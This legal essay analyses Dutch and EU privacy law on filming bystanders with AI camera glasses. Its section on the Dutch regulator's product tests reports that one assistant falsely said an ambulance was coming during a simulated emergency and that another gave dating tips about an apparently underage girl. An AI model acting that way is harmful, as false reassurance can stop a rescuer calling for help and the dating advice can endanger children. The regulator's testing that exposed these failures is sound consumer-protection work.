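She has a modest but real interest in keeping a memory of the song. She cannot film a musician on a busy shopping street without catching other people, and she filmed for only twenty seconds. The man outside the pharmacy appears for two of them, and nobody else will see the footage. It is hard to name an interest of his that overrides hers. The musician appears throughout, but he performs in public and could reasonably expect people to film him.

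The weak point in her argument is her use of glasses. If a phone would have served her purpose equally well, she had a less intrusive option, because people can see someone holding up a phone and can step aside or protest. This may be the best legal explanation of why the rules could lead to a different result for glasses than for phones. It applies less to a cyclist, who needs his hands for steering, than to a tourist, who usually has a hand free. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give this for a short private clip, since it would have to rule that identical footage is lawful when recorded with one device and unlawful with another.

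A blind wearer is in a much stronger position. According to Leudal.nieuws.nl, the AP recognised in its November release that the glasses can be valuable to people who have poor sight or limited literacy or otherwise need help to understand their surroundings. The exemption may already cover a blind man who asks his glasses what is in front of him. If it doesn't, he still has a strong interest in using them, a handheld phone is a poor substitute, and he doesn't need to keep the images. These points don't settle what the vendor may do with the images.

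The broad reading of the AP's headline holds only if neither the household exemption nor legitimate interest covers ordinary private clips. That is difficult to show, because the facts that make such a clip look private, the short recording and the lack of an audience, also help the wearer when their interests are weighed against the bystander's. Hamburg's authority believes that both usually fail. PPC Land reports its conclusion that wearers as well as Meta are legally responsible for getting permission from bystanders. That seems right for most clips that people publish, but for clips they keep to themselves, it appears to give very little weight to how slight the intrusion is.

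Unlike an exempt wearer, a wearer who relies on legitimate interest has to respond to objections under Article 21 of the GDPR. If the man outside the pharmacy objected, the woman would have to stop using his image unless she had compelling grounds to continue. Keeping a souvenir is unlikely to qualify, so she would have to cut or blur the two seconds that show him.

### How strict the AP has been before

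For advertising screens with cameras, the AP said only that companies almost always need consent, which is not a prohibition. This is consistent with its position on AI glasses if the AP assumes that legitimate interest almost never justifies filming passers-by. A company with a screen could still ask for consent, but a wearer in a crowd could not practically do so and would have no legal basis left. The AP's reported statements don't set out this reasoning for glasses, but it would explain why the AP considers filming with them almost always prohibited.

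The assumption is too strict for doorbells and security cameras, and so is the AP's public rule that a private camera may film only the owner's own property. Pels Rijcken en Highberg conclude that people who protect themselves and their belongings may film the "unavoidable" part of the public road if they also follow the rest of the GDPR. They define that part as whatever Article 6 permits in the specific case, so the word alone does little to clarify what may be filmed. Their examples from the AP's 2016 policy are more useful. A late-night supermarket may not film the street to document noisy teenagers, because keeping public order is the municipality's job. A jeweller may film the small strip outside his door if he shows that robbers put on their disguises there.

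The AP has also defended a camera that covered part of a road. In a 2020 case before the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, someone wanted the AP to act against two people who had installed cameras to protect property and people in their care. The AP inspected the site and found no violation, and the court agreed. Only people close to the boundary came fully into view. The owners erased the footage after two weeks, protected the recorder with a password and informed passers-by. The AP was more flexible in this case than the rule it gives the public, and it could be more flexible about glasses than its headline suggests.

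The comparison with doorbell cameras gives the wearer only limited help. A doorbell owner can show which strip of road the camera needs to film to protect the door and mask the rest, but a wearer can't set such a limit because the camera points wherever she looks. The cyclist comes closest to setting one, since he needs to record the traffic around him.

The AP has also been too strict about commercial interests, and the Court of Justice corrected it. The AP fined the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, €525,000 for passing members' details to two sponsors for payment. In the AP's view, an interest was legitimate only if the law recognised it, which excluded purely commercial interests. In October 2024 the Court ruled in case C-621/22 that an interest does not have to be laid down in law as long as it is not unlawful, so a commercial interest can qualify. In the AP's *Jaarverslag 2024*,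 board members Wolfsen, Verdier and Mur (2025) acknowledge the correction and add that the AP is considering whether it needs to explain the rule further.

In an earlier Dutch case that did involve filming, the AP fined VoetbalTV, a company that recorded amateur football matches and put them online, €575,000 because it considered the company's interest purely commercial. A district court annulled the fine, and in 2022 the Council of State upheld that result. It found that the AP had overlooked the company's other interests, such as letting people who could not attend watch the match. The Council of State did not decide whether a purely commercial interest is enough, a question the tennis case later answered.

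A creator can therefore no longer lose merely because he films for money. But the Court was more sceptical about whether the tennis association met the other requirements. The processing has to be strictly necessary, and the Court pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. It also doubted that people who join a tennis club expect the association to give their details to a gambling company. Applying the same tests to the prank videos leads to the result the AP wants, though it takes more reasoning to get there. If the AP still considers commercial filming illegitimate in itself, it is wrong, but in most cases the creator's filming would still be unlawful.

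Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI. The changes would matter to vendors but would not give wearers a new legal basis for filming people.

### Journalism, art and research

The word "almost" leaves room for some filming, including for journalism, art and research. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to make exceptions for these activities where necessary. *AVG & UAVG* (Zwenne, 2024), an introductory course on Dutch privacy law, lists journalistic, literary and academic work alongside household use as a question about the law's scope. But the Dutch implementing act exempts these activities from only parts of the GDPR, while household use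 is exempt from all of it.

Under Article 43 of the act, people who film solely for journalism, or for academic, artistic or literary expression, don't have to give bystanders the usual information, and bystanders cannot use their rights of access, erasure and objection. The chapter that gives the AP its powers doesn't apply either. But a reporter who films a riot with AI camera glasses still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. This is normally legitimate interest, and freedom of the press counts heavily in her favour. If she wrongly judges that her interest outweighs theirs, the people she filmed have to take her to court themselves.

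A wearer doesn't need a press card to claim a journalistic purpose. In *Buivids* the Court of Justice described journalism as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public in any medium, but said that not everything people put online is journalism. It has also held that journalism can be done for profit. Someone who films a rough arrest and posts it to show how the police behaved has a good claim to be doing journalism. A street photographer who uses the glasses can invoke artistic expression, and a researcher studying how pedestrians cross a junction can invoke academic expression if she films for that purpose alone.

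The prank creator may well call his videos art. If a court agreed, he would be exempt from the AP's supervision and the duty to inform people, but he would still have to show that the interests of the people he embarrassed do not override his own. So the exception helps most when there is a good reason to publish, and it can't make every online channel lawful.

### Whether other authorities disagree

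The Swedish and Latvian authorities sound less strict than the AP. Sweden's authority, the IMY, tells the public that filming in public places is usually permitted. Latvia's authority says that recording in public with smart glasses is not prohibited and gives guidance on legal bases, according to *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* by Noerr, a German law firm that opposes a ban.

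The Swedish advice is stricter about sharing. The IMY says that people who share a video with a wider audience, for instance on social media, may have to comply with the GDPR. If so, they need a legal basis, "usually consent", and must inform the person they are filming. The AP gives nearly the same advice about posting a stranger's face, although its headline is that filming is almost always prohibited and the IMY's heading is that it is usually permitted. The Swedish authority starts from someone who films and keeps the footage, while Mur's comment for the AP is about someone who films people unnoticed and then puts the images online.

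So most of the apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about what wearers do. "Not prohibited" also means only that no rule forbids the activity as such, and a particular clip can still breach the GDPR.

Legal opinion is divided on clips that people keep. The CNPD writes that filming passers-by in public is likely to bring a wearer under the GDPR, and that a member of the public who records on public roads could face "serious difficulties" in showing a valid legal basis. Hamburg's authority goes further. According to Noerr, its head announced in July that he intended to ban the use of Meta's glasses in public spaces. Sweden's advice links the GDPR's application to wide sharing, at least for private people. Noerr argues that the purpose of the filming should be decisive, not the place, so that a parent can record a school performance without worrying about Article 6. But it doesn't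 defend everything that stays private, and regards voyeuristic recordings and footage that targets individuals as socially unacceptable on any device.

The authorities disagree mainly about when the household exemption ends, and much less about what happens after that. Until the EDPB addresses unshared clips of strangers, a wearer who keeps such a clip to herself will get different advice in Sweden and Luxembourg.

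## What the tests of six glasses found

The case for treating glasses more strictly than phones depends on the claims that bystanders may not notice the camera is on and that images may go straight to an AI service. The AP tested both claims in the study it published on 19 November, *AI-camerabrillen onder de loep* (AI camera glasses under the magnifying glass). It also tested whether the AI assistant's advice was safe to follow.

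### Six pairs, two of them tested in depth

The AP examined six models on sale in the Netherlands in September and October 2026. They cost from under €100 to over €500, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses*, citing The Register. The AP also looked at their design and documentation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Dutch Watchdog Advises Against Buying AI Camera Glasses* (2026). It tested only two of the six extensively, in simulated situations where a wrong answer could endanger someone. The most alarming results about the assistants therefore seem to come from only two products, though the results on recording lights cover all six.

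The AP did not name the brands. In an ANP news agency report carried by Hart van Nederland, it said this was because it had only taken a sample. According to KBY Technologies, a spokesperson also declined to link any result to a price, saying the study was meant to show the risks of AI glasses in general. InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, lists Meta, TCL/RayNeo, Rokid and HTC among the brands available in the Netherlands, but the AP has not confirmed that it tested any of them.

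### The recording lights

*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, which cites the AP's full report, has the most detailed account of the results on recording. Only one of the six pairs had a recording light that stood out from some distance in everyday lighting. Most of the others had a white light, and some lights were too dim or didn't blink. A sticker could cover the light, and five of the six pairs kept recording once it was covered.

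In its release, as Leudal.nieuws.nl reproduces it, the AP says less precisely that "most" pairs kept filming, and adds that according to the manufacturer this should not be possible. The Dutch text uses the singular "manufacturer", so it is unclear whether all five makers had promised this or only some. For any maker that did, the test shows that its safeguard failed against one of the simplest ways to defeat it.

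It is unclear whether the pair with the noticeable light was also the pair that stopped recording when someone covered the light. If it was, one product on the Dutch market has an indicator that works reasonably well; otherwise, none of the six had a light that was both easy to see and hard to defeat.

The AP's report states that it is technically possible for glasses to detect a blocked light, as the sixth pair shows. Other makers have promised something similar. Samsung has claimed that covering or damaging the light on its upcoming glasses immediately stops the camera. Meta announced in July that its glasses would switch off the camera if they sensed that someone had destroyed the light or physically tampered with it. Putting a sticker over the light is not tampering or destruction in the ordinary sense, so Meta's promise may not cover the method the AP used. Some wearers evidently want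 to hide the light, since a newspaper in China found stickers made for covering it on sale online for 2 to 10 yuan.

The finding that the lights are hard to notice has support from outside the study. Research published in September by the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, found that wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses can fairly easily use the camera without people nearby realising, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026). Hamburg's data protection authority also complained that the light on that model is hard to notice. The evidence that most pairs keep recording with the light covered comes only from the AP.

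### Where the data went

All the AI features the AP tested processed data on external servers, mostly outside the EU. Users did not get enough information about which AI models handled their data or which companies received it, and those companies may use the data to train new models. With one pair, the AP saw traffic to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore.

The Chinese server could have a fairly innocent explanation, for instance that it only passed the data on to Singapore. It is impossible to tell from a server's location who looks at the data or how long they keep it. But even if the explanation were innocent, the privacy statement would have been incomplete, and a wearer who read it carefully would have been wrong about where her images went.

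These results are about AI features and do not show that the glasses upload every clip. Bot Mutiny points out that what Meta's glasses upload depends on the feature and the settings. The woman who films the street musician and imports the clip to her phone may never send it to an AI service. But if she asks the assistant what instrument he is playing, the glasses probably send an image to a server. That image may include the man outside the pharmacy, and she may be unable to find out who receives it. Who is legally responsible for the image is a separate question.

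### Access by strangers and unnoticed recordings

The AP found a serious vulnerability in several of the glasses. Someone nearby could connect without the wearer's login details and take control of the glasses. They could then view photos and videos the wearer had not yet imported to a phone, or use the camera to take new ones.

The AP found a weakness but did not document a series of attacks, and Bot Mutiny stresses that the reports give no count of actual victims. An attacker has to be close by, which makes mass abuse harder but still leaves a risk in places like a train carriage or an office. KBY Technologies adds that the AP did not disclose whether the makers have since fixed the faults.

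During the tests, one pair also made a recording without the knowledge of the wearer, who is supposed to control the camera. The cause could have been a software fault or an accidental touch on the frame.

### What the assistants told people

In the best-known test, someone simulated an emergency and asked the glasses for advice on resuscitation. One pair responded several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A real rescuer might believe this and not call 112, the emergency number.

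The test on protecting minors is harder to interpret. According to the AP's release, one pair of glasses gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor. The spokesperson gave ANP a more specific account. The tester showed the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date, and the assistant gave him tips. When he stressed that the age difference was rather large, the assistant advised him to ask how old she was. The testers stopped there because they considered the result sufficient.

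It is unclear from this account whether the tester told the assistant outright that the girl was a minor. The assistant's advice to ask her age suggests that it either failed to recognise from the picture that she was a child, or recognised this and carried on. Both are serious failures, but a vendor would have to fix them in different ways.

The glasses also made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting warnings about extreme weather. In another test, they did not follow the safety warnings on toys for young children. Overall, the AP complained that the assistants could sound convincing while giving wrong or even dangerous information.

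According to Hart van Nederland, the dating advice and the made-up ambulance came from different pairs. Since the AP tested only two pairs extensively, each probably failed badly at least once. How the other pair did in each scenario also matters, because a shared fault would suggest a general problem with AI assistants, while a fault in only one pair could come from its vendor's choices.

It is also uncertain how much these findings depend on the glasses. The assistant runs on a server, and the same model might well give the same answer through a phone. KBY Technologies suggests that a voice in the ear can seem more authoritative than text on a screen, which is plausible, particularly for someone whose hands are busy with chest compressions. To show this, the AP would have had to compare how people respond to the same advice on different devices.

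### How far six unnamed pairs can take the argument

Testing six pairs is enough to prove that a fault exists. If one pair that Dutch shoppers can buy reports an ambulance that isn't there, then glasses with that fault are on the market, whatever the sample size. The same reasoning applies to the results about the Chinese server and the unnoticed recording.

Six pairs are too few to establish how common a fault is. If the AP had picked its models at random, which it probably didn't, five failures out of six would give a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to more than 99% for the share of all models that keep recording under a sticker. So the fault is unlikely to be rare, but it could affect a large minority of models or nearly all of them. One of two pairs failed the ambulance test. The interval there is about 1% to 99%, so the test gives almost no information about how many models would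 fail it.

Counting models can also be misleading, because some sell far better than others. Meta has sold millions of pairs, but the public, unlike the AP, does not know whether its glasses stopped recording under a sticker or were among the five that carried on. If they stopped, most of the glasses that people encounter on the street could be better than the AP's results suggest. If they carried on, the problem is about as widespread as the results suggest.

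The main drawback of withholding the names is that other researchers cannot repeat the tests on the same products, and makers cannot publicly dispute results that the AP has not attributed to them. The maker of the one pair with a noticeable light also gets no credit for it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom scoffed that people can get product reviews from Tweakers, a Dutch technology site, or the Consumentenbond and do not need the AP for them, but those reviews would at least name the products.

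The AP's reason for withholding the brand names has some merit. If it had named six brands, shoppers might have assumed that the brands it had not tested were safe. A fair compromise would have been to name the products and warn that it had not tested others.

Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, was careful to say only that trust in "the examined camera glasses" is not justified at present, but the advice to consumers covers all AI camera glasses for general use. Extending the findings to all such glasses is easier to defend for the lights, where nearly every pair failed and other researchers found similar problems, than for the assistants. The results will also soon be out of date, since a vendor can change the assistant or fix a security fault with an update. A white light that is too dim in daylight may be harder to fix in glasses that people already own.

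### The rule came before the results

The AP announced on 22 September, two months before it published the tests, that filming others is almost always prohibited. Testing took place in September and October, so the AP may already have had some early results, but the warning, as reported in the press, did not rely on any. According to the ANP report on Nieuws.nl, the AP said that people who appear recognisably in the images by chance also have a right to privacy, which is a legal claim that product tests can neither prove nor disprove.

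The results about the assistants have no bearing on whether filming is illegal. Glasses that gave flawless first-aid advice would film the man outside the pharmacy just as recognisably as the pair that invented an ambulance. The results on medicine leaflets, toys and weather warnings are irrelevant for the same reason. They are all reasons not to buy or trust the product, which is a separate argument.

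The results on the lights matter to the filming rule because they support the AP's claim that bystanders can't rely on the light to know when someone is filming them, though they don't settle what the law requires of a wearer. They also strengthen the argument that filming with a phone is less intrusive, which weakens a wearer's case for relying on legitimate interest. The tests also suggest that a wearer can keep filming with most glasses after deliberately covering the light.

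Better lights would not make the filming lawful by themselves, however, because a wearer outside the household exemption would still need a legal basis.

Every AI feature the AP tested relied on external servers, which matters most for wearers who keep their clips to themselves. If the lawyer Vonne Laan is right that these wearers may not share recognisable images of others with the manufacturer, they could break the rules just by asking the assistant about a scene with strangers in it. On the EDPB's more lenient view, the finding mainly concerns the vendor.

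The security faults slightly weaken the case for private clips. Part of the woman's argument for legitimate interest was that nobody else would see her footage, but with several of the tested pairs she could not be sure of that until she had moved the clip off the glasses. She would probably keep the household exemption, because she never meant to give anyone access. If a stranger took control of her glasses and filmed the street, the stranger would be the one who needed a legal basis, having made the decision to film.

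The rule fits least well when the glasses record without the wearer noticing. She cannot warn bystanders about a recording she does not know about. She also did not decide to make it, and the GDPR's definition of a controller depends on who decides. Once she finds the clip on her phone, she can delete it, and keeping or posting it is then her own decision.

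## What bystanders must be told

A wearer who knowingly films people and falls outside the household exemption must tell them that she is filming. Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to handle personal data transparently. Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, easy to find and in plain language, especially when it is for children. Article 13 lists what the controller must tell people when it collects the data from them, and Article 14 lists what it must tell them when the data come from another source.

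Under Article 13, someone filming with glasses would have to tell each recognisable bystander:

- who she is and how to contact her
- why she is filming and on which legal basis
- what her interest is, if she relies on legitimate interest
- who will receive the footage, and whether she will send it outside the EU
- how long she will keep it
- what rights the bystander has, such as access, erasure and objection, and that he can complain to the AP.

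Bystanders need this information to use their other rights. A man filmed for two seconds outside a pharmacy, for example, can't ask anyone to erase the footage if he doesn't know who has it.

A bystander who notices the recording light and knows what it means learns that the camera is on. He can also see who is wearing the glasses, but he doesn't learn her name, her purpose or anything else on the list. The CNPD says the light doesn't always show every function in use, and France's data protection authority, in *Smart glasses: the CNIL calls for vigilance* (2026), adds that for some uses there is no light at all. So he may be unable to tell whether the wearer is taking a photo, streaming live or asking an AI assistant about him.

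### What the authorities want from a warning

In September the AP said that the light on many glasses is not enough to inform people properly, according to Dagblad010. Dagblad010 doesn't give the AP's reason. People may not notice the light, or they may notice it and still learn too little. A manufacturer can make the light easier to notice by making it brighter, but that wouldn't tell people anything more.

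Hamburg's authority complained about the visibility of the indicator light. PPC Land reports that this depends heavily on distance, angle and the surrounding light. The CNPD makes the same complaint and also warns that people nearby may not even know such glasses exist. It concludes that an indicator light alone does not satisfy Articles 12 and 13 of the GDPR.

EDPB chair Anu Talus said in the board's press release that warnings must be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". Her examples were bright LED lights, sounds or voice cues, privacy-friendly phone notifications and unique designs. A sound reaches people who are looking the other way, though not on a noisy street. A distinctive frame shows people that the glasses have a camera even when it is off, but doesn't show when the wearer switches it on. Only a phone notification could include a name and a link to the full details,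 but it would miss anyone without a suitable phone.

In its statement, the EDPB tells smart glasses vendors not to leave their own duties to wearers, but it also says that a wearer outside the household exemption must comply with the whole GDPR, "notably transparency". Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, is therefore only half right to describe the statement as placing the burden of informing bystanders on companies rather than on wearers.

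### The ticket inspectors' cameras

In December 2018 Stockholm's public transport company, SL, began equipping ticket inspectors with body cameras. The cameras recorded images and sound throughout each shift and overwrote anything older than one minute (initially two), according to a decision by Sweden's data protection authority, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (IMY, 2021). When an inspector pressed a button, the camera saved the previous minute and kept recording. Inspectors had to do this when they issued a penalty fare or faced a threat. Passengers who received a penalty fare also got a printed slip that mentioned photos and film and referred them to SL's website. The authority considered this information inadequate and fined SL 4 million kronor for it.

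According to Mondaq's *New CJEU decision on body worn cameras and the duty to inform*, SL argued that Article 14 applied rather than Article 13 because passengers take no active part in the recording and show no intention of providing data. Article 13 requires the controller to inform people when it obtains their data, whereas Article 14 allows up to a month, as Cassar (2026) explains in *Body Cameras And The GDPR*. Article 14 also makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

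*ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports that a Swedish appeal court sided with SL, relying partly on *Ryneš*. That reliance is understandable, because in *Ryneš* the Court of Justice had mentioned the old directive's exception for disproportionate effort as one way to take a homeowner's interests into account, and that exception belonged to the rules on data obtained from sources other than the person concerned.

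On 18 December 2025, in case C-422/24, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 13 applies. Whether it applies depends on the source of the data, and the source of a passenger's image is the passenger. The Court's press release, *GDPR* (CJEU, 2025), explains that collection can be direct even if the person does nothing and doesn't knowingly provide any data. The Court found support in the text, since Article 14, unlike Article 13, requires controllers to disclose where they got the data. It was also concerned that letting controllers film people first and inform them later could lead to "hidden surveillance practices", a phrase that Lewis Silkin's *A CJEU holiday gift* (2025) quotes from the judgment. The Court added that *Ryneš* had not settled the point.

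The Court did not expect inspectors to recite the whole list. The most important information can go on a warning sign, and the rest can be somewhere easily accessible.

The ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (CJEU, 2026) formally covers only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors on public transport, but nothing in its reasoning depends on tickets or uniforms. In *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, the lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2025) apply that reasoning to dashcams, drones and smart glasses, and they seem right. Informing people may take more effort for a wearer who passes hundreds of them in an afternoon than for an inspector who deals with passengers face to face, but Article 13 has no exception for effort.

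A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) explains that Article 14 covers data that come from someone other than the person concerned. Oddly, this means that a stranger who reposts the woman's clip of the street musician could argue that tracing the man outside the pharmacy would take disproportionate effort, but the woman who filmed him could not.

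### Filming a tram ride

Suppose a man wants to film a tram ride across The Hague with AI camera glasses for his public video channel about trams. The household exemption doesn't apply because he will post the video publicly. Assume he can rely on legitimate interest because he will blur every face before posting, and that the tram company allows filming.

At home he decides how long to keep the unblurred footage and who will receive it. He puts this on a web page, along with his name, his email address, his purpose and the passengers' rights. He leaves the AI assistant off because he might not be able to list every recipient if he used it. The AP found that users get too little information about which companies receive their data.

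Next he needs a notice people can read at a glance. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices, to which the Court referred, a warning sign should state the purpose, identify the controller and mention that people have rights. It should also include anything that might surprise them, such as sending images outside the EU. He prints a card with a QR code and pins it to his jacket. Because he relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 also requires him to present the right to object clearly and separately from the other information.

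The passengers must get this information by the time the wearer starts collecting their data, so he boards with the camera off, walks down the aisle and announces what he is about to do. Most people hear him, but a woman wearing headphones doesn't, a tourist doesn't understand Dutch, and a six-year-old doesn't understand what he means.

Eleven people get on at the next stop. They will be in view before they can read his card, so at every stop he has to pause recording before the doors open, repeat his announcement and start again. He also films cyclists and pedestrians through the windows. Some of them are recognisable, and he can't inform any of them. If a passenger objects, he will probably have to keep her out of the video. He could aim a phone elsewhere, but the glasses film whatever he faces, so he would have to ride without looking in her direction.

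A week later, a passenger emails him to ask for a copy of the footage she appears in. He has a month to respond and has to find her from a description without exposing the other passengers, which is tedious but possible.

The paperwork is therefore manageable, but the plan fails because he can't inform everyone in time. It could work on a nearly empty tram with the blinds down. On an ordinary tram, he could comply only by filming so conspicuously that the glasses would have no advantage over a camera on a tripod. He also has to display his name to strangers, which some wearers would reasonably consider unsafe. SL had printed slips, a website and vehicles where it could put up signs, but Sweden's authority still found its information inadequate.

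### Open filming still needs a legal basis

Mur said that people should not have to fear that someone films them "unnoticed". This makes it easy to confuse the claim that covert filming is unlawful with the claim that filming needs a legal basis even when everyone knows about it.

Covert filming outside the household exemption normally breaches Article 13, but Dutch law exempts journalists from the information duty. Article 41 of the Dutch implementing act also lets other controllers set the duty aside where this is necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect the rights of others. A tenant whose landlord threatens her whenever they are alone might rely on Article 41. In *López Ribalda* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras aimed at supermarket cashiers after their employer had discovered large losses.

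The Swedish decision illustrates that telling people they are being filmed does not replace a legal basis for filming them. IMY fined SL 16 million kronor, of which 12 million was for filming without a legal basis, and perfect notices would not have prevented that part of the fine. IMY accepted that SL had a legitimate interest in protecting its inspectors from violence, but objected to the constant recording of the minute before an inspector pressed the button. This weakens the case of the cyclist who wants to keep a short loop as evidence, although he would record no conversations. The AP also almost always requires consent for advertising screens with cameras, even though the screens have plenty of room for a notice.

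The duty to inform people is still connected to the need for a legal basis. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets online (case C-394/23). It held that processing cannot count as necessary for a legitimate interest if the company did not tell customers about that interest when it collected their data. Given the body-camera ruling, the same probably applies to cameras, so a wearer who relies on a legitimate interest without telling bystanders what it is would have no legal basis either.

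This helps the AP considerably and weakens the position of the woman who keeps her clip of the musician to herself. If the household exemption didn't cover her, she would have to rely on an interest that she never mentioned to anyone she filmed. She would probably lose for that reason, even though the balance of interests may favour her.

### Whether better lights would help

A brighter light that nobody could cover would help bystanders turn away or ask the wearer to stop, and the wearer could argue more convincingly that they expected to be filmed. But the EDPB notes that people may object to being filmed even if they recognise the glasses, and that they may behave less freely when they think someone could be recording them.

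A noticeable light on the glasses probably wouldn't change the AP's conclusion. One of the six pairs it tested had such a light, yet in November the AP repeated its warning without making an exception for glasses of that kind.

A vendor could go further and build glasses that send a short notice to nearby phones, giving the wearer's name, her purpose and a link to the rest of the required information. Combined with a good recording light, that might satisfy the information duty in Article 13 for most people in range. The wearer could then rely on a legitimate interest that she had disclosed, but she would still have to show that filming was necessary and that the bystanders' interests did not override hers. On a café terrace she would often fail to show this, even if everyone there understood what she was doing.

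### The comparison with phones

People often film strangers with phones without telling them, and regulators don't usually call that almost always prohibited. The standard reason for treating glasses differently is that bystanders can see a raised phone. The CNIL makes this point by contrasting a phone, which its owner has to take out and aim, with glasses that film everything the wearer looks at.

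A bystander learns no more from a raised phone than from a good recording light. He can see that someone is probably filming, but he doesn't know who she is, what she wants the video for or how long she will keep it. Article 13 excuses controllers from telling people what they already know, so a person holding up a phone needn't announce that she is filming, but she must still provide the other information the article requires. People can also film covertly with phones, for instance by holding one at chest height and pretending to read a message.

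The fact that phones are visible can still count in the balance of interests, but the same rules apply to phones and camera glasses. Someone who posts phone footage of recognisable strangers without telling them anything breaches Article 13, as a glasses wearer does, unless an exception such as journalism applies.

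## Who is responsible when footage goes to an AI service

A wearer who asks her glasses about something in front of her sends a company an image of the scene, including anyone in it. The company then has its own duties towards those people. How the duties divide between the wearer and the company depends on which of them decides how and why the image is used.

### Sole and joint control

The GDPR assigns responsibility for each operation separately, so capturing an image, analysing it and storing it can have different controllers. A party that alone decides the purpose and essential means of an operation is its sole controller. A company that only follows someone else's instructions, for example by renting out server space, is a processor and has fewer duties. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

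Parties that decide together why and how the footage is processed are joint controllers. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, they must agree who does what, and the people in the footage can exercise their rights against any of them.

The Court of Justice has set a low threshold for joint control. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller for the page's visitor statistics, although it only received them in anonymous form. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because the shop had no control over that. By analogy, a wearer who is responsible for sending an image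 to a vendor isn't automatically responsible for everything the vendor later does with it.

### One question about a building

Suppose a tourist in Delft looks at an old building and asks his Ray-Ban Meta glasses what it is. Two women are talking on the steps and a boy is locking his bicycle, but the tourist isn't interested in them.

The tourist decides to ask the question and where to look. Meta has decided how the glasses respond and whether the recording light comes on. PPC Land reports that Hamburg's data protection authority found the light was only dim during such questions on the first generation of these glasses and stayed off on the second. The three strangers therefore probably get no sign that the glasses have captured them. One can argue that the tourist and Meta decide together on the capture itself.

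The image then goes to the app on his phone. Recordings can stay on the phone or go through it directly to Meta for AI processing, according to *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026), a reply by Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) about using smart glasses in a hospital. The tourist chose to install the app, which Meta wrote. Hamburg's investigators monitored the app's traffic but could not read most of it because it was encrypted. The one channel they could read sent Meta the phone's model, its operating system and a persistent identifier every time the app synced. Meta alone decides about those diagnostic data, which concern the tourist and not the strangers.

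The glasses lack the computing power to do the analysis themselves, so it takes place on a server, according to the technology site nextpit. Particle.news' *Meta’s Ray‑Ban AI Glasses Under EU Scrutiny After Reports of Human Review* reports that Swedish journalists who tested the glasses found that the AI functions need Meta's servers and that paired phones contacted servers in Sweden and Denmark. Meta chooses the model, the server location and any other companies involved, while the tourist only supplies the question.

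The glasses then tell him what the building is. If Meta deleted the image at that point, the strangers would have lost very little privacy. But the Hamburg investigators found a log in the app that recorded each voice command with its time and the text of the answer. They also found that deleting the chat history does not delete the same queries from a separate voice log in another menu. If the wearer withdraws permission to store voice recordings, Meta stops saving new ones but keeps the old ones. He can influence how long Meta keeps his requests, but only within the options Meta gives him.

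People may also look at the material. The Swedish journalists interviewed about 30 annotators in Nairobi who label data for AI systems at the contractor Sama. They described clips from the glasses that showed sex, people in bathrooms and bank card details. Meta confirmed that subcontractors sometimes review content that users share with its assistant, and said it filters the content to protect privacy. If Sama follows Meta's instructions, it is a processor and Meta is the controller for the review.

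Finally, Meta may use the exchange to train its models. Only Meta decides what it trains and for what purpose, but Hamburg's authority considers the wearer jointly responsible.

Other brands may split these steps among more companies, with one making the frame, another running the app and a third supplying the AI model. Anyone who wanted to complain would then first have to find out which company was the controller.

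### What vendors owe the people in the image

The EDPB gives the analysis of a camera image "in which other persons appear" as a notable case in which the AI provider is a controller, alone or jointly with others. A vendor could argue that it is only a processor because it does what the wearer asks. The EDPB's view seems right, though, because a processor must follow its customer's documented instructions, and no wearer instructs Meta which model to use or how long to keep the image. In December 2025, the Court of Justice likewise held an online marketplace responsible as a controller for personal data in an advertisement that a user had placed (case C-492/23).

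Vendors keep their duties even when the wearer is exempt, and according to the EDPB's press release they cannot transfer them to users. So a vendor can't meet them by telling wearers, in its terms of use, to ask everyone for permission. The tourist may have no duties to the women on the steps under the GDPR, but Meta still needs a legal basis for processing their data and must explain that processing to them.

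Meta's best legal basis for answering the tourist's question is legitimate interest. The tourist wants to know what the building is, and a third party's interests count as well as the company's own. The weak point is necessity, because identifying a building does not require recognisable faces. The app or the glasses could cover them before uploading the image. PPC Land mentions that Meta's software already masks faces with a circle before storing some images locally, so the technique is available. Masking would not work for every question, such as when a blind wearer asks whether the person in front of him is smiling. But the GDPR requires controllers to limit data to what they need and to build such protection into their products, and a vendor that uploads every face by default will find it hard to show that it complies.

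The body-camera ruling doesn't fully settle which GDPR article governs the vendor's duty to inform bystanders. If the vendor is jointly responsible for capturing the image, it collects data directly from the bystanders, and Article 13 requires it to inform them at that moment. If it only becomes a controller when the image reaches its server, it can argue that it received the data from the wearer and that Article 14 applies, which has an exception for disproportionate effort. The first view fits the glasses better, because the vendor designed the camera, the light and the upload as one system. It also prevents the vendor from gaining an exception by having its customers do the filming.

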